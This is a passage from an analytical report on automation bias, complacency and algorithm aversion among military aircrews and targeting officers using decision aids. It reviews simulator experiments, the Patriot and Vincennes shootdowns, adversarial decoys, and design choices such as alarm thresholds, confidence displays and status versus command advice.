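Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross ran a much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and asked participants to judge simulated strikes. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

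More detailed information removed the gap. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this as a reduction in aversion and also credits the explanations with more thoughtful evaluations. For a buyer, though, a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the extra strikes are correct. An explanation that makes people equally willing to approve good and bad recommendations makes the tool more persuasive but not safer.

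Approval rates also don't measure how carefully participants examined the evidence. A participant could approve fewer strikes proposed by the system than by a human officer, yet still accept most of the system's proposals without checking the evidence. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

### How aversion and automation bias can coexist

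A pilot can prefer human advice and still fail to check a machine's. The French experiment measured which adviser participants chose when two disagreed, whereas automation bias concerns whether a person looks beyond the aid. Every trial began with a conflict between two images, so participants could tell that at least one source was wrong. A pilot with a single tablet gets no such signal and has to check the gauges to find a conflict.

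Other experiments with two advisers have given mixed results. Marchand and colleagues' review describes one in which people favoured the automation at first but shifted towards the human as they gained experience. In another, 40 people at an air base relied more on the automated adviser as the risk increased, while a similar experiment with 126 students found no clear difference. People who make dangerous decisions are therefore not always averse to automated advice.

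Reading an accuracy label also differs from learning an aid's accuracy through experience. A pilot who reads "70%" before every choice is reminded that the source is wrong three times in ten. In service, the same pilot might see the aid give 200 correct answers in a row, and would have to remember unprompted that it can fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A squadron could therefore ignore a tool in its first month and follow its advice without checking it by the second year.

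Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are studying their choices, and they have nothing else to do. A pilot has to fly the aircraft, and a targeting officer may have a long queue of targets to review. Shereshevsky gives the example of people who find 100 targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. One officer reviewing those 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

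Accounts from the war in Gaza describe much shorter checks. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* repeats the testimony of an Israeli intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. The dispute matters because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day works under very different conditions from a volunteer judging a few simulated strikes.

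Both errors have killed people in wartime. Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after the system misidentified them. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A general warning to distrust the system could have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have made the *Vincennes* crew's error more likely.

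### When the enemy wants the aid to fail

Good test results can lead a crew to trust a decision aid too much when an enemy is trying to fool the aid. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that adversarial, biased or incomplete data can distort AI-supported decisions in unpredictable ways. An enemy who supplies such data will also try to hide that the deception worked.

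In the launcher example, suppose the enemy adds three dummies that the camera software labels as launchers as often as real ones. If the dummies emit no radio signals, a vehicle that both sensors identify as a launcher is still a real one 92% of the time. If each dummy also has a transmitter that sets off the radio sensor as often as a real launcher does, the figure drops to 25%. The second sensor was valuable because its errors were independent of the camera software's, and the transmitters remove that independence. A human controller looking at the same dummies may not help either.

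Some disguises work because designers try to reduce false alarms. *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026) describes drones that went undetected at a US Air Force exercise. Designers have good reason to filter out birds, since alerting the crew to every one would cause too many false alarms, but a drone that looks enough like a bird may be filtered out too. People can also mistake a drone for a bird, but one observer may notice what another misses. If every aircraft in a squadron carries the same software, one successful disguise can get past all of them at once.

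The threat tool from the Iran war would have a different weakness, because an enemy could broadcast false radar signals to make a launcher appear on the map. An automated system might pass the false launcher to every cockpit within seconds, and crews who turned away from it could fly towards a real launcher whose radar was off. A human reviewer might also be fooled, but would have a chance to ask why a launcher had appeared where a drone had recorded only an empty field that morning.

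An enemy could also use repeated false warnings to undermine pilots' trust in the tool. Pilots might then ignore it or switch it off, and the enemy could fire real missiles at them. More scepticism would protect pilots from the decoys but make this attack easier. Pilots need information that helps them decide which warnings to doubt, such as the age of a report or the number of independent sensors behind it.

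## How experiments showed complacency and automation bias

A pilot with a single tablet has to look for evidence against its advice, unlike the aircrew in the French targeting experiment. Experiments from the 1990s tested whether people do this. They used rule-based aids, and most participants were students or airline pilots, so the results are better evidence about human attention than about military crews or machine-learned tools.

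### Missing what the aid misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

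After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its misses than people using one whose reliability kept changing. High reliability can't fully explain this, because some of the constant routines were consistently poor. Seeing a routine switch between good and poor performance may also remind people that it can fail.

When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could therefore see the failures, and missed them only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A pilot trying out a tablet at a desk has the easier task, with no aircraft to fly at the same time.

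This experiment didn't show how many malfunctions people would have missed without automation. Linda Skitka and her colleagues added that comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

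Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). The events were therefore easy to spot for someone watching for them, even while steering.

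The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. A questionnaire would have shown them as slightly distrustful, yet they relied on the aid enough to miss two in five of the events it failed to announce.

The 41% is a poor forecast for a cockpit because the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if a student didn't respond. A student who glanced at it every 30 seconds would have missed two-thirds of such events. A pilot who checked as often would catch a slow oil leak, because the reading stays low and gets worse.

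In another of Skitka's experiments, students working in pairs did not catch more unannounced events than students working alone. All the students had the aid. Forty-eight worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with one flying and the other helping to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of six events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were also just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions.

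One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Another is that both students relied on the same aid, so both were reassured when it gave no alert. Trained aircrew have cross-checking routines that students lack, but Skitka reports that a parallel simulator study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. A second crew member may still help in a military aircraft, but a buyer shouldn't assume that adding one halves the errors.

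### Following the aid against the instruments

Skitka's first experiment also measured commission errors. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Students who said that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, followed more of the wrong instructions (correlations of 0.59 and 0.66). However, they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have formed these beliefs afterward to explain what they had done.

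Two simulator studies suggest that pilots make the same kind of error. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared paper checklists with two electronic versions during an engine shutdown. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that when an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of those using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

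Jovchevski and colleagues give these percentages without the number of crews, so it is unclear how easily chance could explain the gap. If each group had four crews, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in four, compared with about one time in 50 if each group had 12.

The 1992 study also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that working from memory, like relying on an electronic checklist's report of the aircraft's state, discourages crews from gathering information. A paper checklist slows crews down and makes them read the instruments, so removing that delay may also remove a check. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, adds that crews with electronic checklists talked less before deciding, which gave them fewer chances to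 hear a colleague's doubts.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported an experiment with professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the display gave a false warning of an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could help confirm a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

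The same pilots wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Pilots in the study also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot can therefore sincerely tell an investigator or a test team that the instruments confirmed a warning when they did not.

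Shutting down the engine is easier to defend than these results suggest. If leaving a burning engine running is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy one, a pilot should shut down the engine whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 1%. But the pilots could have checked the other indicators first. Shutting down a healthy engine is also worse in a single-engine fighter, where the pilot may then have to eject.

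Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful people also tend to feel accountable.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes student and pilot experiments on accountability that the team ran at the same time. This overlap may be why later accounts sometimes attribute the students' error rates to airline pilots.

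| Experiment | Participants | What the aid got wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1992 | Crews in a simulator | Named the wrong engine | 75% shut it down, against 25% with a traditional checklist |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993 | 40 volunteers | Missed some malfunctions | People with a steady aid caught fewer of its misses |
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Professional pilots | Announced a false engine fire | Virtually all shut down the engine |
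| Skitka, published 1999 | 80 students | Six silences and six wrong instructions | Missed 41% (3% without the aid) and followed 65% |

### Where attention goes

In their 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias largely through attention. A person with several tasks attends to whichever seems to need attention most. Steering goes wrong within seconds if the pilot neglects it, while a system that an aid monitors usually looks fine. When a check finds nothing wrong, it seems to have been unnecessary, so the pilot waits longer before the next one. The pilot gets no sign that the wait has grown too long until the aid misses something.

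This explains why people in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do, and why crews check least under high workload, when a military pilot would most want help. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Practice with an aid that keeps working gives a pilot more reason to attend to other tasks.

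Divided attention can't be the only cause of automation bias, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people doing a single task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways people make commission errors. Some never make the necessary checks, as when the pilot in the oil-light case never looks at the temperature gauge. Others see the contradictory evidence but discount it, as when the pilot sees the temperature rising and decides that its sensor must be faulty too. Others look at the evidence without taking it in, as when the pilot looks at the gauge but doesn't notice that the temperature is high.

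Incomplete checking seems to be the most common reason people follow wrong advice from an aid. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which an aid misdiagnosed a fault in a simulated life-support system. In one, 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly. Only a minority of the participants who had opened all the relevant readings made the error. Moving a gauge next to the advice could help a pilot who doesn't check the reading, but it would do little for one who sees the reading and still believes the aid.

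*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* (2021) mathematically models how advice affects people who do look. In its experiment, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close to each other, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them slower and less accurate.

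In the model, each decision is a race between two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". The first total to reach a threshold determines the answer. In the version that fitted the data, advice slowed the growth of the total for the opposite answer, so evidence of a conflict built up more slowly when the advice was wrongly "no conflict".

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two aircraft are in conflict, and a person decides once the evidence for either answer reaches 20 units. In an easy case, evidence for "conflict" grows at 10 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" at 4, so an unaided person gives the right answer after two seconds. If wrong advice cuts the first rate by 40%, to 6, the person is still right but takes 3.3 seconds. In a harder case, the rates are 7 and 5, and an unaided person is right after 2.9 seconds. The same wrong advice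 cuts the first rate to 4.2, so evidence for "conflict" would take 4.8 seconds to reach the threshold. Evidence for "no conflict" reaches it after four seconds, and the person gives the wrong answer.

Wrong advice therefore does the most damage when the evidence against it is weak. The model is partly reassuring because slowing one answer does not produce the other, so the person still has to take in some evidence before deciding. But this task was built around judging the aircraft themselves, and a pilot who has to open another page to find the contrary evidence may never start weighing the evidence.

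### What more automation gains and costs

An aid that does more of the pilot's job should help more when it is right. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to find out what happens when automation fails. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given task or handled a later stage of the work, which runs from gathering information to carrying out an action.

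With more automation, people performed routine work better and their workload tended to fall, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. The tablet's "Probable switch fault" message is analysis, while "Continue and monitor" selects an action.

A 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, compared two aids for pilots dealing with ice. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail, and the pilot has to respond differently to each. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Performance dropped more with the aid that recommended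 a response.

Manzey and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their first experiment, for which they trained 56 engineering students to manage faults in the simulated life-support system. Some students worked unaided, and the others had one of three aids. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student approved. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, and the size of the benefit depended on how much the aid did. Automation bias appeared with all three aids and was no worse with the more automated ones. Only students with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual work.

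Each of the four groups had only about 14 students, so a moderate difference in bias could easily have gone undetected. The combined evidence from 18 experiments deserves more weight. It gives buyers reason to ask what a recommendation adds to a diagnosis, especially if the pilot already knows what to do once the cause is clear.

### When an imperfect aid still helps

In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid did better overall than students without it, despite all their errors. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed.

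A short formula shows when that trade is worthwhile. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *a* the share of correct advice that crews accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they catch and replace with the right answer. Crews with the aid are then right in

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*w*

of cases. If unaided crews are right in a share *u*, the aid breaks even when

*r* = (*u* − *w*) / (*a* − *w*).

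Suppose crews are right 90% of the time without an aid and accept 98% of its correct advice. If they catch only 30% of its wrong advice, the aid improves their accuracy only if it is right more than about 88% of the time, or (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30). If they catch 90% of its wrong advice, they do as well with wrong advice as they would alone, so the aid never lowers their accuracy.

| Wrong advice that crews catch | How often the aid must be right to break even |
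|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 90% | Any rate |

The same formula applies to the students' results if an unannounced event counts as wrong advice. The students were right 84% of the time without the aid and 94% when it worked, and they responded correctly to 47% of its failures. At those rates, the aid had to work on about 77% of events to match their unaided accuracy. It worked on 88%, so it improved their accuracy overall.

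The formula gives every mistake equal weight, although pressing the wrong button has no consequences for a student and an unnecessary ejection destroys an aircraft. A buyer should therefore calculate separately for each kind of fault, or weight errors by their consequences. The 98% figure also holds only if crews are willing to use the aid. If algorithm aversion led them to accept less than 90% of correct advice, they could do no better with the aid than alone, unless they somehow performed better when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

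Crews may also catch a smaller share of an aid's errors as the aid improves, so it is risky to treat that share as fixed. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and crews catch 70% of its wrong advice but reject 2% of its correct advice. They are right in 95.2% of cases. An update raises the aid's reliability to 95%, but crews grow used to it and catch only 30% of the remaining errors. If they still reject 2% of correct advice, they are right in 94.6% of cases, slightly less often than before the update.

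The aid may also fail on the cases that pilots find hard, such as rare faults with confusing symptoms. The break-even formula still holds, but pilots will probably catch less of the wrong advice in those cases. A buyer who measures the catch rate with obvious errors could therefore overestimate how well crews will do with the aid. Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time and crews in a trial catch 90% of its planted errors. The buyer would expect crews to be right in 96.8% of cases. If real errors are subtler and crews catch only 30% of them, they will be right in 87.8% of cases, which is worse than the 90% they managed alone.

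### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators followed its classifications even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. On that account, the operators made commission errors despite having reason to doubt the system.

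The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado described a less clear-cut case. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew asked for an electronic identification signal and got no friendly reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

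The missing reply therefore seemed to confirm the mistake. The crew may have had general reasons to distrust the display, but they had little evidence about this particular aircraft, and waiting for more would have seemed dangerous if a missile was coming. The students in Skitka's experiment were in a very different position because they knew that the gauges were always right.

The board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews who trusted its classifications were therefore following their training. That training focused on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms, and the software's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad.

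Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise treat the case as partly an organisational failure. They describe the Army's management of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased towards the human. The *Vincennes* shootdown shows that favouring the human doesn't guarantee safety either. An armed force can make automation bias more or less likely through its training and procedures, without changing the software.

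The shootdowns are consistent with the experiments, but they can't show how much automation bias contributed, because investigators can't rerun an engagement with a crew who had the same radar data but no classification from the software. That crew might have held fire, or might have fired at an unidentified aircraft flying towards them.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error shouldn't count as automation bias if the operator's workload was unreasonable. For example, they argue that if analysts using the Israeli targeting system Lavender did not have time to verify its targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from the analysts' bias. The distinction also matters in a cockpit. If a pilot has four seconds to act and needs ten to check the aid's advice, telling the pilot to be vigilant won't help. The aid must be reliable enough to follow unchecked, or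 the pilot should not have to depend on it for that decision.

### Whether complacency is a label applied in hindsight

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a folk model, a familiar term that relabels what happened without explaining it. An investigator may say that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent, but often the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. It is obvious after a crash which gauge mattered, but the crew had dozens of things to look at beforehand.

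In 2000, Moray and Inagaki suggested a way to avoid circular reasoning about complacency. To call someone complacent, an investigator needs a standard for how often that person should have checked and evidence that they checked less often.

A simple version of such a standard balances the cost of looking against the cost of finding out late. Suppose a pilot checks a gauge every *T* seconds. Each check costs *c*, failures that the aid misses occur at a rate of *λ* per second, and each second before the pilot notices one costs *k*. A failure will have lasted *T*/2 seconds on average when the pilot finds it, so the total cost per second is

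*c*/*T* + *λkT*/2.

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/*λk*).

In an invented example, each glance at the gauge takes one second away from looking outside, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed is as bad as 100 seconds of not looking outside. If the aid misses one failure every ten flying hours, the pilot should check the gauge about every 27 seconds. If it misses one every 1,000 hours, a hundredth as often, the best interval is ten times longer, about four and a half minutes.

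The best interval between checks also depends on workload. If a dogfight makes looking away nine times as harmful, the interval triples, to more than 13 minutes with the more reliable aid. A pilot who checks less when busy may therefore be acting sensibly. One who last checked four minutes before a failure may not have been complacent, though one who hadn't checked for an hour probably was.

The standard depends on judgements about *k* and *λ*, and two reasonable investigators could choose different values. Pilots rarely know *λ* either, especially when the tool is new and machine-learned or an enemy is trying to make it fail. But to do the calculation, an investigator must at least state what the crew should have done without using the crash as evidence.

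Laboratory tasks can provide a firmer standard for checking. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated life-support system, students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four specific readings, each hidden until clicked. The researchers could therefore record whether a student had made the necessary checks, and a student who accepted a diagnosis without opening those readings had checked too little even if the aid was right.

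By this standard, the 1993 experiment is weaker evidence of complacency than its fame suggests. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people caught, not how often they checked for them. People whose aid had constant reliability caught fewer failures than people whose aid varied in reliability, but that doesn't prove they checked less often than they should have, because the other group may have been checking too often.

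It is harder to argue that Skitka's students were using their attention sensibly. If they had shifted it from the gauges to something else, their steering should have improved, but they tracked the target no better than students without the aid. They also reported making just as much effort, so monitoring the gauges less apparently brought them no measurable benefit.

Accident boards rarely have evidence of where the pilot looked, because most cockpits don't record it. When a report describes a crew as complacent, a reader should check whether it includes any sign of how they monitored the system before the failure, such as a missed routine call or a page they never opened. The missed failure alone doesn't show that the crew was complacent, though they may have been.

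## Designing the aid and training crews to catch its mistakes

A buyer needs an aid whose mistakes are easy to catch and a course that gives crews practice in catching them. The experiments that compare designs are mostly small simulator studies with civil pilots and rule-based aids, so they are better evidence of which designs cause problems than of how large those problems would be for a military crew.

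### Showing the situation or telling the pilot what to do

A status display shows what is happening, like the tablet's "Probable switch fault", while a command display shows what to do about it, like "Continue and monitor". *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two in the icing experiment, where pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none, especially when the aid recommended a response.

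A wrong command about ice is dangerous because wing stalls and tail stalls need conflicting responses. If ice makes the wing stall, the pilot should push the nose down and add power. If it makes the tail stall, the pilot should pull back, because pushing the nose down can make the stall worse.

Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. They flew 20 simulated approaches, in which the researchers varied whether the aid was right, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on. Wrong information did more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. This is a problem for buyers, because pilots most need help in unfamiliar conditions.

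Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the combined results of 18 experiments on degrees of automation.

A status display can still mislead, because software has to interpret the sensor readings. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the kind of aid that the icing experiment simulated. Ice thickness is a poor guide to how badly an aircraft will fly, so the researchers proposed measuring how the ice affects the aircraft's performance and control. Their simulations showed that waves of rising and sinking air, 8 to 24 kilometres long, could cause errors because the sinking air can reduce an aircraft's performance much as ice does.

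In such a wave, an aid that displayed "wing ice" would be wrong, while one that displayed "performance below normal" would be right but leave the pilot to work out why. The designer therefore has to decide whether the software should only display a measurement or also identify the cause and recommend an action, since each further step saves the pilot some work but adds a chance of error.

The best reason for an aid to give a command, rather than only information or a diagnosis, is that the pilot has little time. A pilot three seconds from hitting the ground can follow "pull up" but has no time to interpret a terrain profile. For a slow oil leak, a diagnosis is usually enough.

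### Advising before the emergency or during it

Most aids recommend a response only after something goes wrong. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested an alternative with 32 professional pilots from German airlines. The pilots sat in an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside them and had to choose where to land after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination.

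Eight pilots used each of four versions of the tablet software. The basic version showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, their runways and the fuel the aircraft would have left. The recommendation version also ranked the airports once the emergency began, and marked up to three as the best. The continuous version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, so that pilots could prepare a plan before they needed one, but it never recommended an airport. The last version highlighted problems continuously in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

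In the final scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for traffic, and many other Hamburg flights would also be diverting there. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
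|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Recommendations clearly made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic (*p* = 0.02 compared with no AI). The researchers had told every pilot that the software considered only what was in its table, so a general warning was not enough. The evidence that continuous support protects pilots is less certain. If adding this support to the recommendations made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as six against three about 16% of the time.

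The colours in a status display can also mislead pilots and steer their decisions, even if the display recommends nothing. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red, although pilots considered them harmless. One pilot with continuous support said red never looked good, and so began to consider Hanover.

Recommendations saved less time than a buyer might expect. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those without AI. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca for an urgent case, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan. Pilots who had no plan when they saw the recommendation had to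 check it first.

Preparation helped less when the situation changed. Pilots spent several minutes securing the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier plan was out of date. A fighter's situation can change much faster, so continuous support probably suits fuel and diversion planning better than missile defence. However, the pilots in this study worked alone, which is unrealistic for an airliner but closer to conditions in a single-seat jet.

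Advising early also answers an objection that pilots raised. In interviews for *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues found that professional pilots would not blindly trust a diversion aid, but also rejected deliberately adjusting their trust in it at the moment of decision. That seems reasonable, because judging the aid's reliability would give them another task just when they have to decide. Pilots need to form that judgement beforehand, which they can do only by using the aid on ordinary flights. In the 2024 study, nine pilots said that continuous support helped them get to know the system or keep track of their situation.

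### Setting the alarm threshold

Designers also have to decide how much evidence should set off an alarm. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and the alarm detects 95% of faults but also goes off on 1% of healthy flights. Over 100,000 flights, it will detect 95 of the 100 faults and give 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

Lowering the threshold would catch more faults but also cause more false alarms. The low and high settings in this table use invented figures for the same 100,000 flights.

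| Threshold | Faults detected | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 15 more faults and adds 899 false alarms, or about 60 for each extra fault. Moving from the middle to the low one adds about 1,000 false alarms for each extra fault. The low threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing a fault is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true if the pilot responds to an alarm by glancing at a gauge, but it is much less likely if the pilot responds by abandoning the sortie.

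This comparison assumes that pilots respond to every alarm, which they won't if most are false. If they act on 95% of alarms at the high threshold but only 60% at the middle one, they will deal with 76 faults at the high threshold and 57 at the middle one, even though the middle threshold detects more. They would have to act on more than 80% of alarms at the middle threshold for it to do better. The best threshold depends on how crews respond, so an engineer can't find it from sensor data alone.

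It also depends on what they have to do when the alarm goes off. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that directs pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour. Its designers set a low threshold so that it would miss very few tumours, and a pathologist who finds none in the marked areas can be fairly confident that the rest of the image is clear. False alarms do little harm here because the pathologist only has to look. A cockpit aid could also use a low threshold for an unobtrusive highlight, though the example of the wet runways in Berlin shows that even a highlight can push pilots towards a worse choice.

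The aid could also use two alert levels. In the example, it could display a red warning when the evidence passes the high threshold and an amber caution when it passes only the middle one. About 44% of the red warnings would be real, compared with fewer than 2% of the amber cautions. With a single alarm at the middle threshold, the pilot couldn't tell the two groups apart. Auto GCAS largely avoids this trade-off because it acts so late that few of its recoveries are unnecessary, but a diagnosis aid can't wait until the engine is about to seize.

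### Explanations and confidence scores

A two-level alarm is a simple way to show confidence. Other aids display a percentage or explain their answers, in the hope that users will know when to check. Most experiments on these features have tested non-experts on simple, artificial tasks.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues report that explanations often encourage blind trust, even among experts. They also cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only under certain conditions, which real applications may not often meet.

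An explanation seems most likely to help if it makes the answer quicker to check. For example, "Probable switch fault: oil temperature normal" directs the pilot to a gauge that could prove the tablet wrong. "Probable switch fault: matches 94% of past cases" may sound more convincing, but it gives the pilot nothing to check. An LLM's explanation needs particular caution because the model generates it the same way it generates the answer, and can give a fluent reason for a wrong diagnosis.

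Seventeen pilots in the diversion study wanted to know exactly what the software took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve or whether the stopping distance allowed for the failed system. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. The general warning before the flight didn't work, but a specific one shown while the pilots were choosing, such as "traffic not included" beside Hanover, might have helped. It might also have been more useful than an explanation of how the software ranked the airports.

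Confidence displays have a better record. In several experiments, they helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, provided that the scores were accurate. Accuracy matters because pilots may use the scores to decide which advice to check. Suppose a diagnosis aid gives 100 diagnoses and marks 80 as "95% confident" and 20 as "50% confident". If the scores are accurate, 14 diagnoses will be wrong, four in the high-confidence group and ten in the other. A pilot who has time to check only the 20 doubtful diagnoses can catch ten of the 14 errors.

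If the confidence scores are unrelated to accuracy, the 14 errors will be spread evenly across the answers, and the same pilot will check about three of them. The other 11 will be labeled "95% confident", which discourages the pilot from checking them. Machine-learned models can be wrong with high confidence, and enemy decoys are designed to cause such errors. A buyer should ask how often answers marked "95%" were right, and whether that rate held for rare faults and deliberate deception.

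Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. The software might hide its recommendation until the user has chosen an answer, or make the user wait. Zhang and colleagues report that such measures reduce over-reliance, but users dislike them and get no help while they are deciding. Some pilots suggested the first method, and one compared it to a captain who keeps quiet about a favoured airport so that the first officer will give an independent view. It could work when the crew has time to think, as with a slow oil leak, but not when a missile is approaching. A squadron could also use it only in the simulator, where the delay is harmless and an instructor can compare the pilot's diagnosis with the aid's.

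### Directing attention when the automation flies

When an autopilot is manoeuvring the jet in combat, the pilot has to divide attention between watching it and doing other work. Kyle Smith and Thomas Schnell studied this problem in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (January 2026). Part of their funding came from Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme to develop AI that can fly a fighter in close combat.

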